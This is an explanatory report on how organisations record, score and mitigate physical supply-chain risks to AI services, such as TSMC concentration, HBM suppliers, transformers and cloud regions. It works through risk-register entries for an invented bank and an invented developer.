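| Joint guidance, March 2026 | Yes | No, apart from "continuity requirements" | No | Asks for assessments of cyber risk |
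| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Energy use only | Yes, for harm to people |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Mainly to prevent theft | No | Energy use only | Yes, for systemic risks |
| DORA | Yes | Yes, for technology services | Yes, in recovery plans | Yes, plus a register of contracts |
| NIS2 rules for data centre companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The texts written for AI give the weakest coverage of supply, power and cooling. General guidance does cover these topics, and NIST refers users of its AI framework to the general one. That works for a large company whose AI team, purchasing department and facilities staff read one another's documents. But a small company that builds its AI risk register from the AI framework alone will probably have entries on bias, privacy and inaccurate answers, and none on the single cloud region where everything runs.

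*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), an October draft from NIST, explains how technology risk registers should feed into the view of risk that senior managers see. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the approach covers supply chains, control systems and AI together, and expresses their risks in terms of money, mission and reputation so that executives can compare them with other risks. It would therefore apply to both a chip shortage and a chiller failure. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 7 December 2026.

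## What do organisations record in practice?

Few organisations publish their internal risk registers, since a register lists its owner's weak points. Outsiders must infer their contents from surveys, the risk warnings that companies file for investors, and the few registers that public bodies release. Surveys record what executives say worries them, and filings describe what could hurt shareholders, usually without a likelihood, an owner or a review date. This evidence can show whether organisations recognise a physical dependence, but it shows much less about how they manage it.

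### Two surveys and their sponsors

DLA Piper, a global law firm, surveyed 975 senior people who invest in AI, develop it or use it in their business, in 13 markets and five sectors. The firm sells advice on AI contracts and disputes, so it benefits when boards worry about their suppliers. According to DLA Piper's *AI's hidden infrastructure risk is now a board-level resilience issue* (2026), 68% of the business users in Australia and New Zealand named cyberattacks as a primary AI risk for 2026, and 48% named cloud or compute failures. The global figure for cyberattacks was eight points lower, at about 60%. The global figure for cloud or compute failures was also lower, according to IT Brief New Zealand, which does not give the number.

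The regional percentages may be based on few people. If DLA Piper spread its respondents evenly, each market had about 75, only some of whom were business users. With 50 business users, the 48% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the eight-point gap on cyberattacks could easily be due to chance.

"Cloud or compute failures" is also a broad category that covers both a burnt-out transformer and a bad software update, so at most 48% of these users had a physical failure in mind.

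Among global respondents to DLA Piper's *A 360° View* (2026), 49% of companies depended on a single cloud provider and 67% agreed that they were exposed to dependency risks, yet 73% expected platform capacity to remain resilient in the first half of 2026. A company can know that it relies on one provider and still think a failure unlikely, which a register would record as high impact and low likelihood. DLA Piper collected the data before the Iran war, and drones damaged Amazon's Gulf data centres during the six months that the forecast covered.

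The other survey asked people much closer to the hardware. DP World, a Dubai port and freight company, worked with a publishing partner, Supply Chain Dive's Studio by Informa TechTarget, to ask executives at data centre organisations which supply chain disruptions their organisations had experienced in 2025. According to DP World's *Security Has Become the Defining Challenge for Data Center Supply Chains*, cybersecurity incidents were the most common, at 67%. Almost all respondents (96%) rated the cybersecurity of systems and components as extremely or very important, ahead of material shortages and rising operating costs.

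In response, 57% were adding cybersecurity measures and 49% were strengthening physical security. DP World, which sells secure transport for servers and GPUs, concludes in its announcement that security has to cover every stage of shipping. It does not report how many executives answered, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

Cyberattacks ranked first in both surveys, but DLA Piper counted them as an AI risk and DP World as a supply chain disruption. The same intrusion at a server supplier could therefore appear under either heading.

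### What large companies tell investors about AI

American listed companies describe their main risks in an annual report called a Form 10-K. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI-related risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in filings up to mid-August 2025. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026) gives the group's later count for 2025 as 83%. It also reports that only 2.7% of directors had disclosed AI expertise.

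The two most common kinds of risk in the Conference Board's breakdown were reputational risk, cited by 38% of companies, and cybersecurity, cited by 20%, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. Neither category is about chips, power or cooling.

The count is good evidence that companies seldom present AI risk as a hardware problem, but it reveals little about whether they have thought about hardware. The reputational category includes damage from "a breakdown in service", whatever the cause, so it could include a chatbot outage that began with a failed chiller.

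Companies also write these warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) describes the drafting as "inherently defensive" and influenced by what other companies disclose. The sixfold rise in two years is probably partly due to lawyers copying one another.

### An AI developer's prospectus

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of risk factors in the roughly 300-page filing. Her headline is about extinction and a dispute with the Pentagon, but the prospectus is also unusually specific about hardware.

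Anthropic names TSMC and warns that a conflict, a blockade, trade restrictions or a natural disaster affecting Taiwan could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips. The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business* quotes the company's view that factories outside Taiwan may not "materially reduce these concentration risks within the foreseeable future". Anthropic says it has already been short of chips at times because TSMC could not meet demand.

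The prospectus also names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the main makers of HBM and warns that a large customer could buy up nearly all of a manufacturer's capacity, according to the Korean journalist 이 in *"HBM도 직접 조달"…증권신고서에 삼성·SK하이닉스 협상 거명*. Anthropic now obtains some accelerators and memory directly through equipment leases and also rents finished computing capacity from cloud companies.

이 sorted the main disclosed contracts by type of chip. Google's TPUs accounted for about 52% of the value, Nvidia's GPUs 32%, Amazon's Trainium chips 14% and AMD's GPUs at least 3%. Those shares give a concentration index of about 3,900, the same as if there were roughly two and a half equal suppliers. But all four families depend on TSMC, so listing only the chip designers in a risk register would overstate how diversified the supply is.

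Direct procurement adds a financial risk. Anthropic signs separate contracts for the chips, the building and the building's operator. If one supplier is late, Anthropic may still have to pay the others, and could spend a great deal of cash without getting any usable computing power. If a transformer arrived a year late, for example, the accounts would record the cost as rent on idle accelerators. Anthropic's commitments came to about $895.4 billion at the end of September, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

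Organisations also record risks involving electricity, water and cooling. According to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, Anthropic warns that higher average temperatures could increase the power and water its facilities need for cooling, and that public opposition could make power harder to secure. By contrast, SpaceX, xAI's owner, did not mention climate change in its prospectus and added water scarcity only in an amendment. Raimonde also describes one such risk coming true. In September 2026 Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside a company's control, after regulatory setbacks and opposition from environmental groups complicated the power supply for a New Mexico campus meant to serve OpenAI.

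According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for infrastructure, and warns that the big cloud companies sell rival models and could favour their own. This competition gives a cloud company a reason to cut a customer's access to computing power even when nothing is broken.

A Korean industry source told 이 not to read too much into the HBM warning, because everybody already knew that three companies made HBM and that supply was tight, and because risk factors are meant to be exhaustive. That is a fair objection to treating the prospectus as news, but the warning names the factory, the country and the possible causes, which makes it much closer to a usable register entry than the usual sentence about "reliance on third parties".

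### A chip designer, a cloud company and a customer

Older annual reports from three other companies show how the description changes with a company's distance from the factory. Netflix is the example of an ordinary AI user, since it uses AI in its business but earns its money from films and series.

| Company and filing | Physical dependencies | How specific | Where it puts them |
|---|---|---|---|
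| Anthropic, 2026 prospectus | Advanced chips, HBM, electricity, water, data centres | Names TSMC, Taiwan and the three HBM makers | Among risks to the business, apart from warnings about what its models might do |
| Nvidia, year to January 2025 | Wafers, memory, packaging, assembly | Names TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in its description of the business; gives lead times of over a year in some cases | Under demand, supply and manufacturing |
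| Microsoft, year to June 2024 | Land, energy, networking supplies, servers and GPUs | Lists the kinds of input | Under operational risks, with outages |
| Netflix, 2024 | Amazon's cloud | Names AWS and says that switching would be difficult | In a risk factor about AWS |

Nvidia, Microsoft and Netflix's separate warnings about AI concern other things. Nvidia's are about the responsible use of its technology. Microsoft's cover flawed algorithms and biased data, among other problems. Netflix mentions rivals that might gain an advantage from generative AI, and uncertainty over copyright.

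All three companies disclose a physical dependence, but none classifies it as an AI risk. Companies nearer the customer's end of the chain also give less detail. Netflix names only its cloud provider, which is reasonable because it cannot influence where AWS gets its electrical transformers.

These filings predate the Gulf strikes, and companies revise their wording every year. They also describe the danger more fully than the defences. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission generally object when a company softens a risk factor by describing how well it manages the risk, so a company with a tested backup site and a company with none may publish almost the same paragraph. In register terms, a filing describes the risk before any response and gives little indication of residual risk.

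### A register anyone can read

Governments are more open about national risks than companies are about their own. The United Kingdom publishes a National Risk Register, which describes a plausible worst case for each serious emergency and places it on a grid of likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition has an entry for the failure of the national electricity transmission system, in which the whole country loses mains power without warning. A data centre operator could copy that scenario into its own register.

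The same edition discusses AI separately, as a "chronic" risk that builds up over time and is not plotted on the risk grid. Its examples are misinformation and the loss of economic competitiveness. The government has since moved chronic risks into a separate publication. This split makes sense for a government that has to plan for blackouts regardless of what uses the electricity, but it leaves the link between the two kinds of risk unstated.

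National scores also do not transfer directly to individual companies. A nationwide power cut would do the country the most harm, but a company could lose its AI service to a local fault that no national register would include.

### Missing, or filed elsewhere?

The critics are right about the AI section of most registers, as far as outsiders can judge. The AI disclosures that companies make are mainly about reputation and cybersecurity, much like the AI frameworks that many organisations start from. But it would be wrong to conclude that organisations have overlooked the physical layer altogether. It often turns up under other names:

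| Likely heading | What it tends to cover | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The cloud provider or chip designer | The factory behind two suppliers |
| Continuity | Fire, power cuts and failed cooling | Whether the backup site can run accelerators |
| Geopolitical | Tariffs, export controls and war | Which AI services would stop |
| Financial | Prices and fixed commitments | Deliveries that never come at any price |

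Geopolitical risk is getting more attention. In a survey by the law firm Clyde & Co (2026), 72% of organisations said that geopolitical volatility was affecting their performance, up from 49% a year earlier. The survey also found organisations restructuring to reduce their exposure to single markets, suppliers and jurisdictions. Clyde & Co reported these findings in its section on geopolitics and covered AI separately, under governance. An organisation that separated the two in the same way could have a good plan for losing a Taiwanese supplier without telling the people who run its AI systems.

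Respondents to a survey by Allianz Commercial (2026), which sells business interruption insurance, counted such interruption among the operational risks of AI, alongside failed systems and errors that spread through automated workflows. This could include a chip shortage or a cooling failure, though the respondents may have been thinking mainly of software.

Other organisations probably have no entry anywhere. Lawyers Weekly reports DLA Piper's finding that 60% of respondents rely on AI suppliers they have no authority to oversee or audit. Such a company can still record that its chatbot supplier might fail, but it can't easily find out what that supplier depends on.

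Anyone checking a register should therefore search the supplier, continuity, geopolitical and financial entries before deciding that the physical layer is missing. An AI section that refers to those entries can be short. Without those references, the organisation may have recorded a cloud region's failure as a moderate problem for its website without considering how it would affect its AI service.

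## How is a physical chokepoint written up and scored in a risk register?

Writing a useful entry takes five steps: trace what the AI service depends on, describe the risk in a sentence or two, name an owner, score the risk, and choose a warning sign and a review date. Most of the results go in NIST's twelve columns.

This section uses two invented organisations as examples, and all figures about them are illustrative. One is a bank that buys fraud screening from an AI supplier, which runs the service in a single cloud region. The other is a developer that serves paying customers from its own cluster of accelerators in one building.

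### Tracing the dependency

The bank should start with the service it would miss, and ask at each level what that service runs on and what could take over:

1. **Service.** The model checks card payments. Without it, staff can hold and review suspicious payments by hand for three days before the backlog gets out of control.
2. **Supplier.** One software company runs the model, and the bank has no second supplier.
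3. **Cloud region.** The supplier rents accelerators in one region. It keeps a copy of the model elsewhere but has no accelerators reserved there.
4. **Chip.** The supplier tuned the model for one make of accelerator, so moving to a region without that chip would take weeks of extra work.
5. **Site.** The region's data centres share a grid, and one earthquake, flood or war could reach all of them.

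The bank can stop tracing there. TSMC and the HBM makers come next, but if they stopped production, the region's installed chips would keep running and the bank would do nothing differently. The developer has to go further, to its transformer, its chillers and the chips it has ordered for next year. It makes sense to stop tracing when the next step would not change any decision.

A bank that keeps a DORA register can copy the names of the supplier and the cloud company from it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises buyers to require an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a system. These lists mostly cover software, models and data, so the bank must ask separately about regions and chips, preferably before it signs the contract.

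Quinn and colleagues recommend tracing dependencies in both directions. After tracing fraud screening down to the region, the bank should list everything else it runs there. If the customer chatbot is on that list, an outage in the region will stop both services on the same day.

### Describing the risk and naming an owner

Quinn and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of a concern that nobody can analyse. In their improved version, a hurricane causes a storm surge, which floods the data centre, damages file servers and costs the company revenue.

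"Concentration in Taiwan" fails the same test as the floods, because it is a condition and not an event. The two organisations could write:

- **Bank:** War, fire or flood puts the cloud region out of use for a month or more. The supplier has no accelerators reserved elsewhere, so fraud screening stops and the bank loses about $200,000 a day once its reviewers can no longer cope.
- **Developer:** A fault or fire destroys the building's only main transformer. A replacement takes months, so the cluster shuts down when the generators run out of fuel, and the developer loses about $500,000 a day in sales.

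One entry can cover several causes if the organisation would respond to them all the same way. The supplier's bankruptcy would also stop the bank's fraud screening, but it needs its own entry because a second region would not help.

The risk owner may leave the daily work to a separate risk manager. At the bank, the head of fraud operations is a better owner than whoever manages the supplier's contract, because the head of fraud operations would bear the loss and can compare the cost of a second region with the cost of more reviewers. At the developer, the owner should be the head of data centre operations, provided that person has the budget to buy spares.

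### Time to survive and time to recover

Time to recover is how long a part of the supply chain takes to return to full function. Time to survive is the longest that the rest of the chain can keep meeting demand without it, as MIT News explains. If time to recover is longer, customers go without for the difference.

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* describes a model based on these measures, which Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues developed during three years of work with Ford. The model estimates how losing each supplier would affect Ford, whatever the cause, and leaves likelihood to be considered later. According to The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*, Ford uses the method to rank suppliers, track its exposure daily or weekly, and decide where to send resources after a disruption.

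The bank can survive for 3 days, and its supplier needs 30 days to find accelerators in another region and test the model there, so the gap is 27 days if the supplier starts the move on the first day. CME left its trading at the failed site in 2025 because it expected a short outage. If the bank's supplier also waits for a repair, each day of waiting would cost the bank another $200,000.

The developer can do the same for each thing it relies on:

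| What stops | Time to survive | Time to recover | Gap | Loss a day | Loss over the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | 10 days | 2 days | None | $500,000 | None |
| Chillers | None | 14 days | 14 days | $500,000 | $7 million |
| Main transformer | 10 days | 300 days | 290 days | $500,000 | $145 million |
| New chip deliveries | 120 days | 365 days | 245 days | $400,000 | $98 million |

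The trade newsletter Supply Chain Digest calls a supply chain very robust when time to survive exceeds time to recover at every point. For the developer, this is true only of the grid. It can go without new chips for 120 days because its existing machines have some spare capacity, and after that it has to turn new customers away.

The 300-day figure for the transformer comes from three-point estimation. The developer thinks it might get a replacement in 4 months if another site has a suitable spare, will most likely need 7, and could wait 28 if it has to join the ordinary queue. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a companion to its guidance on registers, gives a formula that counts the most likely value four times, so the estimate is (4 + 4 × 7 + 28) ÷ 6 = 10 months. This average is well above the most likely value because delays can be much longer than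 expected but only a little shorter.

### Expected yearly loss

Expected yearly loss is the likelihood of an event in a given year multiplied by its impact in money. The impact on the bank is $6 million, made up of 27 days at $200,000 a day plus $600,000 to move and retest the service.

For the likelihood, suppose the cloud company has run an average of 25 regions for ten years, or 250 region-years, and has lost two regions for a month or more. That is 0.8% per region per year, which the bank rounds to 1%. The bank's expected yearly loss is 1% × $6 million = $60,000.

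That 1% is based on little evidence. If both losses came from one war, as with AWS in the Gulf, the bank has seen only one bad event. A region far from any conflict is also safer than average. The bank therefore records a range of 0.3% to 3%. It also allows for a recovery of 14 to 90 days, which puts the loss between $2.8 million and $18 million. The expected yearly loss could then be from $8,400 to $540,000.

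That range is somewhat too wide because one end combines the two lowest figures and the other the two highest, and neither combination is likely. A Monte Carlo simulation, which Epoch AI uses for chip shares, would give a fairer range.

The developer's loss is $145 million in sales plus $5 million for the transformer. At a 0.5% chance a year, its expected yearly loss is $750,000. Adding the cost of idle accelerators would count part of the loss twice, because the lost sales would have covered that cost.

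A yearly average can hide how large a single loss would be. Four short outages a year at $15,000 each also cost the bank $60,000, but a bank would worry more about losing $6 million at once. A single $150 million loss might bankrupt the developer if it had $100 million in cash, even though an average of $750,000 a year sounds manageable. The register should therefore include the loss per event as well as the yearly figure.

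Large organisations can also draw a loss exceedance curve, which plots the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, an organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more.

### The finished entries

| Field | Bank | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 14 | 3 |
| Priority | 4 | 1 |
| Risk description | Cloud region lost for a month or more, so fraud screening stops | Main transformer destroyed, so the cluster shuts down |
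| Risk category | Supply chain | Physical and environmental |
| Likelihood | 1% a year (0.3% to 3%) | 0.5% a year (0.2% to 1%) |
| Impact | $6 million ($2.8 million to $18 million) | $150 million ($60 million to $420 million) |
| Exposure rating | $60,000 a year ($8,400 to $540,000) | $750,000 a year ($120,000 to $4.2 million) |
| Response type | Mitigate | Mitigate |
| Response cost | $40,000 a year | $400,000 a year |
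| Response description | Tested copy and reserved accelerators in a second region | Share of a spare transformer held with other sites |
| Risk owner | Head of fraud operations | Head of data centre operations |
| Status | Open | Open |
| *Linked record: residual risk* | $10,000 a year | $150,000 a year |
| *Linked record: warning sign* | Cloud company advises customers to leave the region | Gas levels in the transformer's oil pass the maker's limit |
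| *Linked record: next review* | In three months | In three months |

The last three rows go in the longer record linked to the entry. NIST's template for that record has fields for dependencies and a follow-up date, so the results of the tracing step can go there too.

The bank calculates residual risk by repeating the calculation with the response in place. A tested copy cuts its recovery from 30 days to 5, which reduces the gap to 2 days and the loss to $1 million, or an expected $10,000 a year. The response saves an expected $50,000 a year at a cost of $40,000. For the developer, a shared spare cuts recovery to 60 days and the loss to $30 million.

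A warning sign should come before the loss and have an action attached. Quinn and colleagues contrast a log that can reveal a break-in afterwards with a rise in outside scanning that may precede one. AWS's March 2026 advice to leave the Gulf regions was a good warning sign for customers in Bahrain, because the second zone there did not fail until April. The bank could write: "If the cloud company advises customers to leave, start the move within 24 hours." Gas in a transformer's oil often means a fault is forming inside, and detecting it may give the developer time to look for a replacement.

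The organisations should also review the entries early if something important changes, such as the supplier moving to another region or the wait for transformers doubling.

### Two suppliers that share a region

The bank might add a second fraud-screening supplier. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance a year of stopping for more than three days because of a problem of its own, such as a failed update. If these failures are independent, the chance that both suppliers stop in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or once in 400 years. The chance that both are down at the same time is smaller still, because two unrelated failures in one year would seldom overlap.

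A shared input changes the sum, as it did for the three HBM makers. Suppose that both suppliers rent from the same cloud region, and that the region has a 3% chance a year of failing for more than three days. (This is higher than the 1% in the bank's entry because it includes shorter failures.) The bank loses both suppliers if the region fails, or if the region survives and both fail separately:

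0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0324, or about 3.2%

That is about once in 31 years, or 13 times the first estimate. If the 5% already includes regional failures, the answer is about 3.0%, so this detail makes little difference.

| Change | Chance of losing every supplier |
|---|---|
| Two suppliers in one region | 3.2% |
| Each supplier's own failure rate halves | 3.1% |
| A third supplier in the same region | 3.0% |
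| The region's failure rate halves | 1.7% |

Nearly all the risk comes from the region, so switching to better suppliers or adding more barely reduces it. The hard part is finding the shared input and estimating how often it fails. Suppliers can usually tell a customer how often their own service has stopped, but few customers ask what two suppliers have in common.

Quinn and colleagues suggest a separate entry for combinations like this. A register with entries for a website outage and a help desk outage may need a third for losing both at once. They do not explain how to calculate the joint likelihood, and multiplying the two likelihoods would give 0.25%.

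### What coloured grids hide

Many registers use a grid instead of money, with likelihood on one side, impact on the other, and colours from green to red. Suppose that a chance below 5% a year counts as low and one above 30% as high, while a loss below $1 million is low and one above $10 million is high. A company then rates two risks:

| Risk | Chance a year | Loss | Grid rating | Expected yearly loss |
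|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt in chip deliveries | 4% (low) | $200 million (high) | Medium | $8 million |
| Faulty software update | 35% (high) | $1.2 million (medium) | High | $420,000 |

The grid ranks the software update first, although the chip halt costs 19 times as much in an average year. It also gives an $11 million halt and a $2 billion halt the same rating, because the top box has no upper limit.

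Cox (2008) analysed such errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. Typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. When likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more damaging events tend to be rarer, the grids can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

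The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is common because many situations mix frequent small problems with rare large ones. An AI register usually includes both, such as wrong answers every week and the loss of a region perhaps once in a century.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would arguably rate the weekly spill more serious, but the frequent leak adds up to 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much.

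NIST's grid is particularly unhelpful for chokepoints because, in the version that Quinn and colleagues adapt from an older NIST guide, an event with a very low likelihood can never rate higher than "low", however severe its impact. The numbers in their sample register can also mislead. For a natural disaster that cuts communications, the register multiplies a likelihood of 0.4 by an impact of 0.3 and gets "12% (Low)". Readers could mistake the 12% for a probability, but it is a likelihood multiplied by an impact score that isn't measured in money.

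Specialists disagree about whether to keep grids. Krisper would replace them with ranges and probability distributions, while Cox would allow them if users are careful and explain the judgements behind them. Quinn and colleagues prefer numbers but accept that using them is not always possible.

A grid is good enough for ranking risks such as stolen laptops and broken printers. For a chokepoint, the register should include a dollar estimate and its range, and anyone who wants a colour for the board can derive it from those figures. The bank's range of $8,400 to $540,000 looks imprecise next to a single orange square, but colleagues can see which assumption produced it and dispute that assumption.

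### Severity times occurrence times detection

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in advance. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that multiplying the ratings makes no sense because they are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. The 1,000 combinations of ratings also produce only 120 different scores, so very different problems can get the same score. Among problems that affect one vehicle in three, the car industry's manual gives a score of 360 both to a dangerous failure that has a fairly good chance of being caught at the design stage and to a flaw in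 fit and finish that nobody can catch at that stage.

The detection rating works especially badly for chokepoints. A long halt at TSMC would rate 10 for severity and perhaps 1 for occurrence. Its detection rating could be 1, because everyone would notice the halt at once, or 10, because nobody could reliably detect it in advance. The total score would then be either 10 or 100. A formatting error in a chatbot's answers, rated 2 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 7 for detection, scores 112, which is higher than either. Krisper asks whether a hazard becomes any less severe because someone can detect it.

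Wheeler suggests rating a risk from 1 to 5 on each scale and writing the digits side by side, with severity first. The TSMC halt would then score 511 or 515, well above the formatting error at perhaps 144. But ranking by severity puts every imaginable catastrophe at the top, however unlikely. NIST would leave out the most far-fetched ones, such as a meteorite hitting the data centre.

The American and German car industry groups dropped the risk priority number from their joint handbook in April 2019, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*. They replaced the number with a table that turns the three ratings into a high, medium or low priority for action.

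### A likelihood nobody can estimate well

The developer's hardest entry to score is a war over Taiwan, because there are no past cases to count. If the developer leaves the likelihood blank, the entry will probably end up at the bottom of the list, as if the chance were zero. Confidently giving a single figure would be nearly as bad.

The developer can start with a range. NIST recommends asking several experts separately, so that they don't just agree with the most senior person, and training them with questions such as whether they would bet $100 that the true value falls within their range. In one of its examples, a poll puts the chance of an attack on a payroll system at 50% to 70% and the loss at $1.7 million to $2.4 million. NIST multiplies the range of losses by the average chance, 60%, and gets $1.02 million to $1.44 million. Using the full range of chances as well would give $850,000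 to $1.68 million. Including that uncertainty matters more for Taiwan, where the likelihood is the least certain number in the entry.

Next, the developer can split "war over Taiwan" into scenarios and include other causes of a halt. It can survive 120 days without new chips and then loses $400,000 a day:

| Scenario | Chance a year | Length of halt | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
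| Earthquake or new export checks | 5% | 3 months | None | None |
| Blockade | 1% | 12 months | $98 million | $980,000 |
| Invasion | 0.3% | 3 years | $390 million | $1.17 million |

The total is about $2.15 million a year. It would be about $700,000 if the blockade and the invasion were a third as likely, and about $6.5 million if they were three times as likely. The least likely scenario contributes the most, so the developer should not drop it. Published estimates of what a war would cost the world economy don't belong in the impact column, which records the developer's own loss.

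The developer can check the experts' estimates against published forecasts. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus publish probabilities for questions about Taiwan, and research groups sometimes survey specialists. The developer has to read the exact question, because a forecast of an invasion doesn't cover a blockade, and convert the forecast to an annual probability. A 10% chance within five years is 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1% a year, if the annual risk is constant.

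The entry should record the date and wording of each forecast so that reviewers can later compare it with what happened, as NIST recommends. Forecasters can be badly wrong even about ordinary markets, as IDC was about phone shipments in 2026. Comparing old estimates with outcomes will show which experts tend to be overconfident, though it will not establish the probability of a war.

Sometimes the developer can avoid the argument by calculating a break-even likelihood. A measure that costs $1 million a year and would save $50 million in a blockade pays for itself if the chance of a blockade is above 2% a year. If the experts' estimates range from 0.3% to 3%, the choice is a matter of judgement. If the measure costs only $100,000 a year, the threshold falls to 0.2%, below the whole range, so even the most sceptical expert should support it.

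A war would also trigger several of the register's risks at once. Chip deliveries would stop, transformers from China might too, and cloud prices would probably jump. Expected yearly losses can still be added together when events are linked, but the chance of a ruinous year is much higher than one would estimate from the entries separately. The developer should therefore work out the combined loss for one Taiwan scenario and compare it with the cash it holds.

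### Faults that give a poor entry away

| Fault | Typical wording | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| No consequence | "Reliance on TSMC" | Which service stops, for how long and at what cost |
| No owner | "Owner: AI governance committee" | One named person with a budget |
| No trigger | "Monitor the situation in Taiwan" | A sign, a threshold and an action |
| Same event counted twice | The lost region appears under supplier, continuity and AI risks, each time at $6 million | One full entry, with references to it from the other sections |

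Another mistake is closing an entry too early. In the sample register from Quinn and colleagues, the company responds to the natural disaster by buying insurance for $125,000, and the entry is marked "Closed". Insurance may replace lost income, but it does not reconnect the customers, so the risk still needs an owner and a review date.

Counting the same event twice is the hardest fault to spot, because each entry looks reasonable by itself. Three copies of the bank's entry would add up to $180,000 a year instead of $60,000. But if three departments would each lose $6 million when the region fails, all three losses are real, and the bank should add them together in one entry. The expected yearly loss is $180,000 with either one entry or three, but the board can see the 1% chance of losing $18 million at once only if the losses are in a single entry.

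## Which measures reduce the exposure?

Keeping a copy of the data in another country is one of the cheapest and most useful measures. Measures against a long halt in chip production cost far more and take years, so only governments and a few very large companies can attempt them. Spare parts, second suppliers, contracts and insurance fall between the two in cost, and each helps with only some failures.

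### What buyers and cloud customers can do

Storing ten terabytes in a second cloud region costs a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary prices and takes a few days to set up. After the March 2026 drone strikes took down its website, the business news publisher EnterpriseAM restored it by moving to AWS servers in another jurisdiction and manually recovering missing data from its own computers. Customers whose only copy was in Bahrain never recovered their data. Local law can be an obstacle. In DLA Piper's survey, 61% of respondents in Australia and New Zealand said that rules on the location of data and computing had made them rethink or delay AI projects.

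Running the service in a second region costs more. Rogers, in *Public Cloud Costs Versus Resiliency*, priced several designs for Uptime Institute, using a simple application that stores no data of its own. If the unprotected version cost $100,000 a year, the others would cost:

| Design | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Copies in several zones of one region | $145,000 |
| A second region that takes over after a failure | About $150,000 |
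| Two regions running all the time | More than $200,000 |

Rogers warns in *How Resiliency Drives Cloud Carbon Emissions* that recovery under the middle option can be slow and that capacity is not always available. An AI customer therefore has to reserve accelerators in advance and pay for them while they sit idle, which makes this option more expensive than it first appears.

*Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026) describes how Uber reduced its idle backup capacity. The company used to keep enough computers in each of two regions to handle all its traffic, so half were idle. Now less important services use the spare machines until a region fails, then give them up to critical services. This cut the capacity Uber needs from 2 times its traffic to 1.3 times, with 99.97% availability. An AI customer could similarly run experiments or overnight document processing on its reserved accelerators.

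A second availability zone is still worth having, since Rogers found that spreading copies across zones costs no more than keeping them all in one. But *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) points out that a second zone did not protect everyone in the UAE, where two of the three zones went down simultaneously. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises customers to make their service resilient within one region first, then add regions, and to use several cloud companies only for the most critical applications. That order is sensible where the main danger is a building fault, but a second region matters more than a second zone where the danger is war.

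A second AI provider mainly helps with everyday faults. According to Uptime Institute (2026), Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability for its Claude programming interface over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. If two providers had that record and failed independently, both would be down at the same time for only about 12 minutes in 90 days. Software causes many of these faults. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), based on 156 serious incidents at a large AI service, classed about 60% of failures as faults in the inference engine, the software that runs the model.

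Adding a provider takes weeks or months, mostly for testing. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that companies hosting openly available models report errors inconsistently. Some return an error message with a status code that means success, and others return nothing, so a program that switches providers automatically may not detect that the first one has failed.

Customers who all switch at once could also overload the provider still working. Microsoft had a similar problem inside its own network on 12 November 2026. According to Bracewell's *You Haven’t Got Mail* (2026), a software defect stopped some of the servers that handle email traffic, partly because the Teams service had moved its traffic onto them 15 hours earlier. The system sent the load to the remaining servers until more than 80% had stopped responding. Full recovery took about 36 hours.

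A smaller model on the organisation's own computers would work even if every cloud region were down. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Preparing it takes a few weeks, and its answers will usually be worse than the larger model's. The invented bank in the previous section could instead keep its earlier, simpler fraud-detection system, as long as somebody updates it.

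Manual procedures lengthen the time to survive. Even with a tested second region, the bank has a gap of two days. Training enough reviewers to cover that gap would save $400,000 if the region failed. At a 1% chance of failure a year, the expected saving is only $4,000 a year, so the training makes sense mainly because the same staff can also cover short software outages. The reviewers need regular practice, because people forget how to do work that a machine normally does.

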